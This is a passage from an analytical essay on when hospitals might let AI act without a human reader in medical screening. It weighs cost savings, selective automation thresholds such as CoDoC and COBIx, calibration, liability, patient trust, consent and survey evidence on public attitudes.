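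The saving is worth so much more than the health effect that the ranking hardly depends on whether women's health improves. Compared with one reader and AI, AI alone saves another £12.8 million per 100,000 women, but the model also predicts 29 more deaths from breast cancer and a net loss of about 10 QALYs. At the model's threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the NHS could buy about 640 QALYs with that money. This is also an opportunity-cost argument, but here the women being screened lose health to benefit other patients, provided the NHS spends the money on those patients.

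The two models differ mainly in their estimates of false alarms. The Singapore model uses a specificity of 89.3% for AI alone and 95.4% for two radiologists. The British model's accuracy figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI alone appeared to recall fewer women than two radiologists. Because humans discussed the flagged cases in that trial, the British model may underestimate how many false alarms AI would produce without them.

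### How much of the saving requires removal?

A hospital can get some of these savings, such as the S$780,000 estimated for Spine AI, while a human still reads every scan. Only the benefits in the last column of the next table count in favour of removing the human altogether.

| | Saved by replacing one of two readers | Added by removing the last reader |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, reading cost per mammogram | S$12.50 | S$17.50 |
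| Britain, lifetime cost per woman invited | £31 | £128 |
| Norway, radiologists' reading time per year | 3.3 full-time years | 3.3 full-time years at most |

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that two radiologists read each of Norway's roughly 247,000 screening mammograms a year, but that a reading takes a minute or less. It puts a year's readings at 6.5 years of full-time work, or 9% of the radiologists' workload at the country's breast centres. If the second reader takes as long as the first, replacing one of them would free only 4.5% of the radiologists' time.

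Following up a recalled woman takes about an hour, so a small rise in recalls can cancel the time saved by automation. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra follow-up would take 4.6 years of work, more than replacing one reader saves. If Norway used an AI whose specificity was six percentage points below that of two radiologists, as in the Singapore model, following up the extra false alarms would take about 12 years of work. Norway's radiologists now spend 9.4 years on reading and consensus meetings combined, so removing them from reading could leave them with more work than before.

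### Audits and harder work

Removing the human also adds work and expense. Nash and colleagues suggest auditing the AI by rereading a random sample of the X-rays it clears. If the AI misses one abnormal film per 1,000 cleared, and each rereading takes one minute, a radiologist would spend almost 17 hours, on average, to find each miss. The British breast-screening model includes £3.89 per mammogram for computer systems, governance and staff time, nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee. The Singapore model includes a S$5 fee for the AI but leaves out the cost of integrating it into hospitals' systems.

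The share of time saved may also be smaller than the share of scans automated. Suppose a radiologist reads 600 easy X-rays at one minute each and 400 difficult ones at four minutes each. An AI that takes over the easy ones removes 60% of the X-rays but only 27% of the radiologist's reading time.

The remaining work may be more tiring, and Nash and colleagues warn that this could lead to more errors. Radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure what one looks like, and trainees would get less practice at recognising one. Mixing some normal films back into their lists could help, but it would use up part of the time saved. In the Bangladeshi trial, participants who saw a specialist had more complex cases on the AI days, with an average complexity score of 2.80 compared with 1.06 on the other days. The specialists kept up their pace, but the trial didn't measure whether they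 were more tired or made more mistakes.

### Who receives the savings?

The benefit condition is about wellbeing, so money saved by automation counts only if it improves somebody's life. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a Canadian study that separates the cost of care from the cost to patients and their carers, such as travel and lost income. The study compared AI screening of 202 people at an Ontario clinic with a hypothetical alternative in which a doctor referred them all to an ophthalmologist.

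| Cost per 100 patients | Referral for everyone | AI screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists' fees | C$8,240 | C$2,233 |
| AI fees | – | C$5,686 |
| Patients' and carers' costs | C$19,998 | C$5,729 |
| Total | C$28,238 | C$13,648 |

Patients and carers receive about 98% of the saving, mostly because fewer of them have to make another trip. The health system saves only C$321 per 100 patients. It pays ophthalmologists C$6,007 less, but the AI fee takes up 95% of that. Canada has no standard fee for this service, so the researchers used an American one. If the fee were half as high, the health system would save about C$3,160. How the savings are divided between the public and the AI's maker therefore depends heavily on the price they negotiate.

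When an AI saves a radiologist's time, the benefit depends on how the hospital uses that time. Replacing one reader with AI at Norway's largest breast centres would free about a third of a full-time post at each, probably too little for a centre to employ fewer people. Patients would gain if the radiologist used the time to reduce a waiting list. If the centre cut staffing instead, taxpayers might gain while patients waited just as long.

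Automation can also help people the existing service misses. In the American trial of young people with diabetes, those who had never had an eye examination were more likely to be Black, Hispanic or from poorer households, and everyone in the AI group got one. But among those the AI flagged, Black participants and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, seemed less likely to go to the follow-up appointment. The flagged group was too small to confirm this difference, but if it is real, some of the people who gained most from the screening were also the least likely to get the care that should follow it.

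## Should the human be removed from whole tasks or only from some cases?

Muyskens and colleagues apply their three conditions to a whole task, so a hospital reaches the same decision for every patient, whether the scan is easy or hard to read. Under selective automation, the AI decides alone in the cases where it is likely to be right, and clinicians decide the rest. The programs that clear normal chest X-rays and low-risk mammograms are simple versions of this.

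### How the sorting works

1. The AI gives each case a score, for example from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is).
2. Developers run it on validation data, which are stored cases with known answers that the AI didn't learn from, and measure how often it is right at each score.
3. They choose thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9, beyond which the AI is right often enough to decide alone.
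4. They test the thresholds on fresh cases, because thresholds that suit one set of patients may do worse on another.
5. In use, the AI decides the cases beyond the thresholds and sends the others to clinicians.

The next table shows invented results for 10,000 scans.

| AI's score | Scans | AI's errors | Radiologists' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 6,000 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,500 | 420 | 210 |
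| Above 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 442 | 260 |

This AI fails the error condition on the whole task, because it makes 442 errors and the radiologists make 260. But it makes fewer errors than they do on the 6,500 scans with very low or very high scores. If the AI decides those scans and the radiologists read the other 3,500, there are 232 errors in total, fewer than either would make alone.

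### Two thresholds for mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this on stored mammograms from Germany. Their AI clears scans that score below the lower threshold. A radiologist reads all the others without seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist calls a scan normal but it scores above the upper threshold, the AI shows a warning. The researchers assumed radiologists would accept every warning.

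The team set the lower threshold so that the AI would catch 97% of cancers in the validation data, and the upper one so that 98% of normal scans would trigger no warning. They then tested these and other settings on 82,851 scans from two screening sites that were new to the AI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans the AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
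| Selective automation, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| AI clears more and warns less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| AI clears less and warns more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In the main setting, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and specificity was 1.0 point higher (before rounding), although the same AI working alone was worse than the radiologist on both. The warnings led to the detection of the extra cancers. The last two rows show how much the results depend on the thresholds, which determine how many false alarms the programme accepts for each extra cancer it finds.

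The comparison favors the AI more than it appears to. The study counted only cancers that Germany's two-reader screening had found, so two readers together would score 100% by definition. If the AI cleared a cancer that both radiologists had also missed, the simulation didn't count the error. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI and paid for the study.

### Learning when to hand a case over

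A threshold on confidence takes no account of whether the clinician would do any better. CoDoC, a system from Google, does. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it to sit on top of an existing AI without changing it. It learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It then estimates, for each score *z*,

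advantage of the AI at *z* = λ × (gain in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (gain in specificity)

where the gains are over the clinician, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. If the advantage is positive, the AI decides. Otherwise the clinician does. In practice, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain, the AI usually decides at very low and very high scores and the clinician decides in between.

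The estimates are hard to make with few past cases, because many thresholds may fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths the data to settle on one answer. Smoothing did better than a simple search for thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, and made almost no difference when there were many.

CoDoC matched the sensitivity of double reading on stored British mammograms from 25,856 women and cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities it gives, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a fall of about 21%. The AI was less accurate for women over 70, and CoDoC sent more of them to human readers even though it had no information about age.

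The results for tuberculosis give weaker support to selective automation. The team tested CoDoC with five commercial programs on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but didn't improve the two most accurate ones. The team then trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which should give the best result any rule based on confidence could reach, and there was still almost nothing to gain.

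When an AI is better than the available radiologists at nearly every score, sending them the uncertain cases adds work without improving accuracy, so the error condition favours automating the whole task. A clinic with no radiologist may also choose to automate the whole task, because it has nobody to review the uncertain cases. Elsewhere, radiologists and AI have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI at recognising early scarring of the liver. Combining them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

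### Following one bowel biopsy

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that confidence is too narrow a basis for deciding who handles a case. CoDoC could leave a grave diagnosis to the AI because the AI was confident, and the German design takes no account of the patient's history. Jia and colleagues propose six factors:

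- The type of task, including exactly which inputs and patients the AI can handle.
- The clinical context, such as symptoms, history and other test results.
- How critical the decision is for the patient.
- The AI's confidence.
- The AI's known failure modes, meaning the situations in which it often goes wrong.
- The known failure modes of humans.

These factors determine whether each case goes to the AI alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the AI's help. The main example is COBIx, a program that examines biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30% to 40% of the biopsies are normal.

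Suppose a man of 60 has had diarrhoea for months, and a doctor examines his bowel with an endoscope and takes a biopsy. It would go through these steps:

1. The laboratory confirms that the sample is from an adult's colon or rectum and has the standard stain.
2. It checks his history. If he has had a transplant, the biopsy goes to a pathologist, because COBIx hasn't learned to recognise graft-versus-host disease, a rare complication.
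3. COBIx checks the image. A blurred or folded slide, or one with too little tissue, also goes to a pathologist.
4. COBIx marks out structures such as glands and cell nuclei, and classifies the biopsy as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal (cancer-related or not, urgent or not). Even a small area of suspected cancer makes it abnormal.
5. If COBIx isn't confident, a pathologist reads the slide and can ask for the program's opinion. If it is confident that the biopsy is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the program's help.
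6. If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, the endoscopy report decides the route. If the doctor saw nothing wrong, COBIx issues the report alone. If the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide.

The last step may be the most valuable because it uses evidence that COBIx doesn't have. Suppose (with invented numbers) that COBIx confidently calls 2,565 biopsies normal and is wrong about 65 of them, or about 25 per 1,000. Suppose also that the endoscopist noticed something abnormal in 52 of those 65 patients, and in 250 of the 2,500 whose biopsies really are normal. Pathologists would then read 302 more slides and catch 52 errors. The error rate among the biopsies that COBIx still reports alone would fall to about 6 per 1,000.

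Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for this kind of rule in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. In their model, a human and a machine each have access to only some features of a case, and neither can distinguish cases that differ only in the features it lacks. They prove that the algorithm that performs best alone can do much worse when paired with a human than one designed for the cases it will receive.

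The endoscopy check doesn't help with diseases that the endoscopist can't see. Microscopic colitis, a cause of long-lasting diarrhoea, usually leaves the bowel looking normal until someone examines the tissue under a microscope. The man in the example could have it, and he would be relying on COBIx alone to detect it.

Jia and colleagues propose this workflow but report no trial of it. They write that regulators haven't approved any device for autonomous use, but they overlook IDx-DR. Two of them co-founded Histofy, a pathology AI company, and own shares in it.

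### When 95% confidence doesn't mean 95%

An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

So if a calibrated AI is 95% confident in each of 1,000 answers, about 950 of them are right.

Neural networks are often overconfident. Training pushes the probability of the right answer towards 100% on the training cases, even after the network gets them all right, and a large network can fit those cases almost perfectly. It then gives similarly high probabilities to its answers on new cases, where it makes more mistakes. Most classifiers also have to divide 100% among a fixed list of answers, so an image unlike anything in the training data can still get a confident label.

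Suppose a hospital will accept 10 wrong all-clears per 1,000, so it lets the AI clear any scan with a stated confidence of 99%. If the AI is right only 96% of the time at that level, the hospital gets 40 wrong all-clears per 1,000 instead. It can avoid this by measuring the AI's actual accuracy at each score and setting the threshold from that, much as Leibig and colleagues did. Inflated scores then do little harm, as long as higher scores still go with higher accuracy.

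The measurement holds only for similar patients and equipment. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography AI at an American centre that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy fell. After they retrained CoDoC on local cases, the AI and radiologist combined did better than either the AI or a single radiologist alone, with 55% fewer human readings. A hospital that had kept the old thresholds would not have been protected from the AI's lower accuracy.

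Developers can also measure uncertainty separately from the diagnosis. Sarah Verboom and colleagues did this in a Dutch study of 41,469 stored mammograms, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), because networks "tend to be overconfident in their predictions". Their AI was certain about 38% of the scans and much more accurate on those. Letting the AI decide those scans alone left recalls and cancer detection almost unchanged. It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so their scans would more often go to human readers. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) reports a similar test on chest X-rays. For detecting fluid around the lungs, adding a measure of uncertainty cut the share of patients referred to experts from 69% to 36%, with no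 loss on the study's measure of accuracy.

An all-clear can be uninformative even if the program giving it is perfectly calibrated. About 6 in 1,000 women in German screening have cancer, so a program that gave every woman a 99.4% chance of being healthy would be calibrated without using any mammograms. A threshold of 99% would be far too low here, because a woman who just reached it would have a 1% chance of cancer, which is higher than average.

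### Confidence and prescriptions

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should not prescribe drugs autonomously unless its confidence is calibrated and it abstains when that confidence is low. With no clinician present at the first decision, the confidence score alone determines whether anyone reviews the prescription.

They also want the AI to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. When the evidence doesn't favour one treatment over another (aleatoric uncertainty), the AI should show the clinician the competing options. When it has seen too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), it should show no recommendation, because the clinician might defer to one that has no sound basis. Third, they require a record of the reasoning behind each decision, so that others can audit it and decide who is responsible for an error.

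In a survey of 136 American clinicians who prescribe, about 67% would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated way of passing cases to a clinician. When the evidence was evenly balanced, 71% wanted to see the options and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the AI lacked experience of similar patients, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation. Only 5% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold.

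Many of the surveyed clinicians would not accept AI prescribing even with these safeguards. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients without a clinician's approval, and support for new prescriptions was 5% or less. Most of the clinicians came from one university hospital system, and the survey measured what they would accept, not what is safe.

An AI that abstains in 30% of cases still acts alone in the other 70%, and those patients get no more human review than they would if it never abstained. LaRocco and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that their requirements "collapse" much of what autonomy means.

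### Comparing the two frameworks

Most of Jia and colleagues' factors correspond to one of Muyskens and colleagues' conditions.

| Factor | Closest condition |
|---|---|
| Type of task | None (it defines the sub-loop to which the conditions apply) |
| Clinical context | Error condition, for a particular patient |
| How critical the decision is | Harm condition |
| AI's confidence | Error condition, for a particular case |
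| AI's failure modes | Error condition |
| Humans' failure modes | Error condition, on the human side of the comparison |

Jia and colleagues expect faster results and less work for pathologists, but none of their factors corresponds to the benefit condition. The factors don't require the gain to be large, or the AI to do as well as a human in the cases it decides alone. Muyskens and colleagues require both, but offer no way to treat two patients differently within the same task, so they would have to reject an AI that is excellent on most scans and poor on the rest.

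A hospital could combine the two by applying the three conditions only to the cases that the AI would decide alone. It would then have to compare the AI with humans on those cases, which are mostly easy. In the invented example at the start of this section, radiologists make errors on 2.6% of all scans but on only 0.5% of those with scores below 0.1. An AI with a 1% error rate on the low-scoring scans would look better than the radiologists' average but would make twice as many errors as they do on those scans.

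### The errors nobody sees

Selective automation sends a case to a human when the AI has low confidence in its answer, so the mistakes no human reviews are those the AI makes with high confidence, such as clearing a scan that shows cancer.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of a later version of the Vara software in which radiologists still read every scan.

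| | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI tagged as normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers radiologists found among them | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 tagged scans | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Both rates are very low, but the difference between them is a little worrying. Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully and missed some cancers that would have counted in the first column. The gap could also be due to chance, or to radiologists choosing which scans to read with the AI. Neither column includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

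The AI's warnings led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that radiologists had at first passed as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI and recalled 15% fewer women. But a hospital could keep the warnings and still read every scan, so the 204 cancers are not a reason to leave scans unread.

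A better defence is the amount of work the readings take. With two readers per scan, radiologists did about 8,600 to 15,500 readings for each cancer they found among the tagged scans. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, that is roughly 90 to 170 hours of a radiologist's time. Many screening programmes could probably find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, but this defence holds only if they actually do so.

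Human readers also make confident mistakes. In the test half of the Dutch study, the AI would have confidently missed one of the cancers that screening had found, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. One of her two radiologists had also passed that breast as normal, so a single human reader might have missed the cancer too.

Rereading a random sample of cleared scans would rarely reveal confident errors, because at a rate of 0.13 per 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. Validation data can also include too few cancers to rule out such errors. For one American data set, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. Even if none of the 26 had fallen below the threshold for clearing a scan, the true share of cancers below it could have been as high as 11%.

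A low average error rate may also hide errors concentrated in one kind of patient. Jia and colleagues cite a prostate cancer program that performed poorly on certain unusual forms of the disease. Once pathologists know about such a weakness, they can write a rule that sends those cases to a human. Until then, the AI may clear nearly everyone who has that form of cancer, and do so with high confidence, so a stricter threshold might not help them.

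## Do patients lose anything that error rates do not measure?

Suppose an AI makes no more errors than experts, its errors do little harm, and patients gain a lot from removing the human. A patient could still complain that nobody answered for a mistake, that a machine did something they wanted a person to do, or that nobody told them only an AI had read their scan. The last two complaints could arise even if the AI never made a mistake.

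### Who answers for a mistake?

Muyskens and colleagues think that when the radiologist is removed, the surgeon or orthopaedist in charge of the patient is still "ultimately responsible" for decisions about care and has to meet the same standard of care as before.

This covers the treatment but not the reading of the scan. If a radiologist misreads a scan today, the patient can complain about both the radiologist and the surgeon who relied on the report. If a program misreads it, either the surgeon takes on the radiologist's share of the responsibility or nobody does.

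Putting all the blame on the surgeon would be unfair. Surgeons can choose whether to open the images, but they don't control which scans the program learned from, where the hospital set its threshold, or whether last week's update made the program worse. Price complains that hospitals leave the safety of AI to whichever clinician is in the room, and the same complaint applies to leaving that clinician with all the blame.

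The law may also discourage surgeons from disagreeing with the AI. Muyskens and colleagues quote a finding by Tobia and colleagues that physicians whose AI advises standard care can lower their risk of liability by accepting the advice. If the AI advises something non-standard, physicians get no similar protection from rejecting it. A surgeon who doubts a program may therefore be legally safer going along with it when it supports the usual treatment. (The finding is about advice on treatment, so it applies only loosely to a program that grades scans.)

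If a screening programme let an AI clear mammograms alone, as in the strategy the AITIC trial tested, most women with a clear result would get a letter and see nobody. A woman whose cancer the AI had missed would have no treating doctor to hold responsible.

Nash and colleagues write that no established framework exists for deciding who is accountable for an AI's errors. The instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the professional using it responsible for all resulting decisions, a rule that is hard to apply when no professional took part. Some would hold the maker liable, and others the hospital that chose to use the AI.

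The maker designed the program and can correct a fault everywhere at once. It can also spread the cost of compensation across all scans. If one scan in 100,000 led to a claim of S$500,000 (invented figures), charging S$5 more per scan would cover it. But the maker can't stop a hospital from using the program on patients it was never meant for, or make the hospital test it again after buying a new scanner. The hospital controls both, though it can't see much of how the program learned.

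Matching liability to control seems fairest. The maker would answer for faults that appear in normal use, the hospital for using the program wrongly or failing to monitor it, and clinicians for their own decisions. Many errors will have several causes, and Nash and colleagues expect court cases to settle some of the disputes. Meanwhile, a hospital could compensate the patient and recover the money from the maker later.

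Compensation is only part of accountability, though. An insurer can pay for an error, and the AI in Utah's prescription pilot is insured. But patients may also want someone to find out what went wrong and explain it to them. A hospital can make a named person responsible for this without having that person review every case.

Patients don't agree on whom to blame for errors involving AI. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* describes an Irish survey in which 656 of 1,024 patients said that the radiologist and the AI tool would both be at fault if both had read a scan and the result was wrong. That finding doesn't show whom they would blame if only the AI had read it. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a survey of 162 outpatients, 71% felt doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI.

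### Can a patient trust an AI?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that relying on AI could damage the relationship between patients and doctors. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If an AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis or choosing treatments, doctors ought to defer to it.
2. Patients then depend on the AI's judgement instead of the doctor's.
3. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them. It also involves believing that they care about your interests, or that they have an obligation to you.
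4. An AI has no motives and can't be morally responsible for anything, so patients can rely on it but can't trust it.
5. Patients who depend on AI for important medical decisions may therefore lose some of the trust that makes the relationship with a doctor valuable.

Hatherley illustrates the third step with a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday. The burglar predicts her behaviour but doesn't trust her the way a man with a chronic illness trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Losing that trust would have practical effects too, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

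Muyskens and colleagues cite Hatherley's paper for a claim about trust in medicine as an institution, but Hatherley explicitly leaves institutional trust aside and discusses only trust between people. He also accepts that AI would probably have little effect on trust if doctors used it as another tool, like a stethoscope. Hatherley may not disagree with Muyskens and colleagues about Spine AI if it only measures the spine and the patient trusts the surgeon to interpret the measurements. They would disagree more if the program issued a diagnosis that the surgeon simply followed.

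The argument is also a weaker defence of the human check than it seems. If doctors ought to defer to a better AI, a doctor who reviews its output should usually pass on its judgement. The patient is then mostly relying on the AI whether or not a doctor reviews the output, though they may believe they are trusting the doctor's opinion. A doctor can still care about the patient and help them decide what to do without a radiologist checking the scan first.

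Patients can trust a radiologist they never meet if trust means holding someone to an obligation, because the radiologist has a duty to read the scan carefully and deserves blame for not doing so. If trust depends on personal goodwill, patients have less to lose if AI replaces the radiologist, who may know them only as names on a list. Patients might also trust the people who choose and monitor the AI, much as they trust a hospital to maintain its scanners.

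Hatherley's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure whether trust falls when AI takes over. Some evidence comes from Dora, an automated voice system that phones NHS patients, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports that 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10. Dora replaces a conversation with a clinician, so this is a harder test than replacing a radiologist whom patients never see.

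But a patient can be satisfied with a phone call without trusting the caller in Hatherley's sense, and people who dislike automated calls may not finish them. In a separate review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call. At least two of the people who wrote the paper work for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

### Does it matter that patients rarely meet radiologists?

In *Keeping the “Human in the Loop” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jotterand and Bosco (2020) say it is unclear whether AI will make medicine more or less humane. According to Muyskens and colleagues, Jotterand and Bosco would allow medical AI only if it serves human ends, respects personal identity and promotes human interaction.

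Muyskens and colleagues regard the third criterion as the crucial one. They accept that removing any human probably reduces human interaction, but argue that patients seldom see a radiologist and are unlikely to notice. The surgeon would still discuss the results and obtain consent for an operation. Surgeons and radiologists might lose touch with each other, but Muyskens and colleagues doubt that this would make medicine seriously less humane.

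This reply is convincing for reading scans. Taken literally, the third criterion would also rule out the machines that analyse blood samples, since they don't promote human interaction either. A more reasonable criterion would be that patients get no less human attention overall. Automating scans could meet it if doctors got more time with patients, but not if the hospital used the savings to employ fewer doctors.

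The reply is less convincing for prescriptions. Some doctors renew them without speaking to the patient, so an AI that asks about side effects might give those patients more attention than before. But if the doctor normally sees the patient first, the patient may mention during the appointment that the tablets cause dizziness, or that they stopped taking them after a bereavement. An AI could ask about both, but the patient might not tell it.

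The reply doesn't work at all for telling patients about a serious diagnosis, because patients do meet the person who tells them. Muyskens and colleagues never claim that it does, but their three numbered conditions wouldn't prevent a hospital from automating that conversation.

### What makes a task "importantly human"?

The fourth condition in Muyskens and colleagues' abstract, that the task is "not essentially or importantly human", might fill this gap, but they don't define the phrase.

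One possible test is whether AI can do the task, but that would make the list of human tasks shrink with every new model. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue against looking for tasks that only humans can do. They propose four questions that responsible medical care has to answer:

- What is true?
- What ought to be done?
- Who is the person receiving care?
- What does this mean here and now?

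Grading a spine scan mostly involves the first question. Renewing a prescription also involves the second, because a drug that works may no longer be worth its side effects. Telling someone they have cancer involves all four, because the doctor has to judge how much the person wants to know and can take in that day.

The questions help identify tasks that involve more than getting the facts right, but they don't clearly separate those tasks from purely factual ones. Even the cutoff between mild and moderate narrowing depends partly on what doctors intend to do about it. Tambone and colleagues also warn that just having a human present isn't meaningful oversight, so calling a task importantly human doesn't justify keeping a radiologist who signs reports without thinking about them.

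Another test is whether part of what the patient receives is another person's attention. A spine measurement is equally useful whoever makes it, but the value of a doctor's comfort may depend on who gives it, because the patient values that somebody who understands what dying means has chosen to sit with them. On this view, it can matter that a person does a task even if an AI finds better words.

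*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) points out that technology can change moral beliefs as well as practices, as mechanical ventilation changed how people understand death. Similarly, patients may come to think it normal to hear a result from an AI. But this wouldn't prove they had lost nothing, because people also stop expecting things they can no longer get.

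The harm condition covers only what happens if the AI errs, so it can't replace this fourth condition. A patient who hears from a machine that they are dying may lose something even if the diagnosis is right. Under the benefit condition, the loss could count against the gain in wellbeing, but a large enough gain would then outweigh it. Anyone who thinks patients are owed a person at such a moment will want a separate condition.

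Hospitals can often satisfy that condition easily by having the AI read the scan and a person explain the result. This is harder in a clinic with no doctor, where a strict rule might leave patients with no explanation at all. There, it makes more sense to make human contact the default and let patients choose the AI if they prefer it to waiting.

### Do patients have a right to reasons?

Many AI systems can't show how they reach their conclusions. Anderson and Anderson (2019) argue in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?* that this isn't a significant problem from a patient's perspective. They think the most important question is whether a program detects more cancers than human pathologists do, provided it has learned from a suitably diverse group of patients.

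This is plausible if the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. Radiologists can't fully explain how they recognise a tumour either. But patients also use reasons to decide what to do. Someone considering spinal surgery needs to know where the narrowing is, how it relates to their pain, and what might happen without an operation. The surgeon can explain this using the scan and the patient's symptoms, without knowing how the neural network works.

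Reasons also help patients challenge a result, but an all-clear is harder to explain. Spine AI can highlight the part of the scan that led to a grade, but no highlight can show that a program properly checked everything it called normal. A patient who still has symptoms would probably benefit more from a second reading than from an explanation of the first.

### Being told, and asking for a human

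In the Irish survey, 993 of 1,034 patients (96%) said hospitals should tell patients if AI helps to report their images. More than half wanted to give written consent, and fewer than 10% thought posters or leaflets would be enough. Briody, who led the work, told Silverberg that this preference was surprising and "may reflect a fear" of AI reading scans alone without patients' explicit approval. If so, hospitals that let AI read scans alone have more reason to ask for consent than hospitals that use it to assist a radiologist.

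Muyskens and colleagues point out that patients are unlikely to notice the change, which makes telling them more important. Telling them also takes little effort and can make care safer. Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label reports that an AI has written, let patients opt out, and explain how to get a radiologist's opinion. A surgeon who sees the label knows that nobody else has looked at the scan, and a patient whose symptoms get worse knows to ask for a second reading.

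A right to opt out can create much more work for radiologists. Suppose an AI would clear 600 of every 1,000 chest X-rays alone. Radiologists would have to read another 30 X-rays if 5% of those patients opted out, but another 400 if two thirds did, which would cancel most of the work saved. A right to ask for a radiologist afterwards would probably add less work, because fewer people would use it. Where there is no radiologist, patients who use either right may have to wait for one.

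Some patients would find these rights hard to use. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified as members of a minority or marginalised group. Participants worried about alienation, loss of autonomy and poor explanations. Some of the practical barriers they raised, such as language and disability, could also stop a patient from opting out.

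### Where the 80% and 5% come from

Nash and colleagues write that 80% of people in a survey supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. The figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which reports an online poll of 1,021 adults in Great Britain by J.L. Partners in December 2024. Nash and colleagues instead cite a 2023 article about patients' views of AI in radiology.

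The pollsters asked which of these statements was closest to people's own view (shortened here).

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% is evidently the sum of the three answers that include AI, so it already contains the 5%. People could choose only one answer, so the 5% counts only those who liked autonomous AI best, and others might still accept it. In another question from the same poll, 37% were comfortable with AI analysing scans "instead of a human radiologist", and about as many were uncomfortable.

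The college concludes that the public wants radiologists to oversee AI "regardless of its capabilities", but the poll question didn't specify how capable the AI was. The poll also didn't cover a limited use, such as clearing normal X-rays, or a choice between an AI's report today and a radiologist's in four months. The college represents radiologists, who have an interest in the answer, though the poll's wording doesn't look especially slanted.

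Other surveys also found limited support for AI working alone, but the figures vary with the question.

| Survey | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,041 patients in Ireland | Allowing AI to be the only reader of their scans | 20.4% agreed |
| 518 patients in the United States | AI reading mammograms alone | 4.4% accepted it |
| 1,518 adults in the UK | "AI only" making or ruling out a cancer diagnosis | 59.8% did not support it |

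AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* gives the Irish figure, and EMJ's *Majority Support AI-Assisted Mammograms, But Few Trust It Alone* gives the American one. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) reports the UK survey, which dates from November 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. In that survey, 97.4% supported diagnosis by a pathologist with AI's help.

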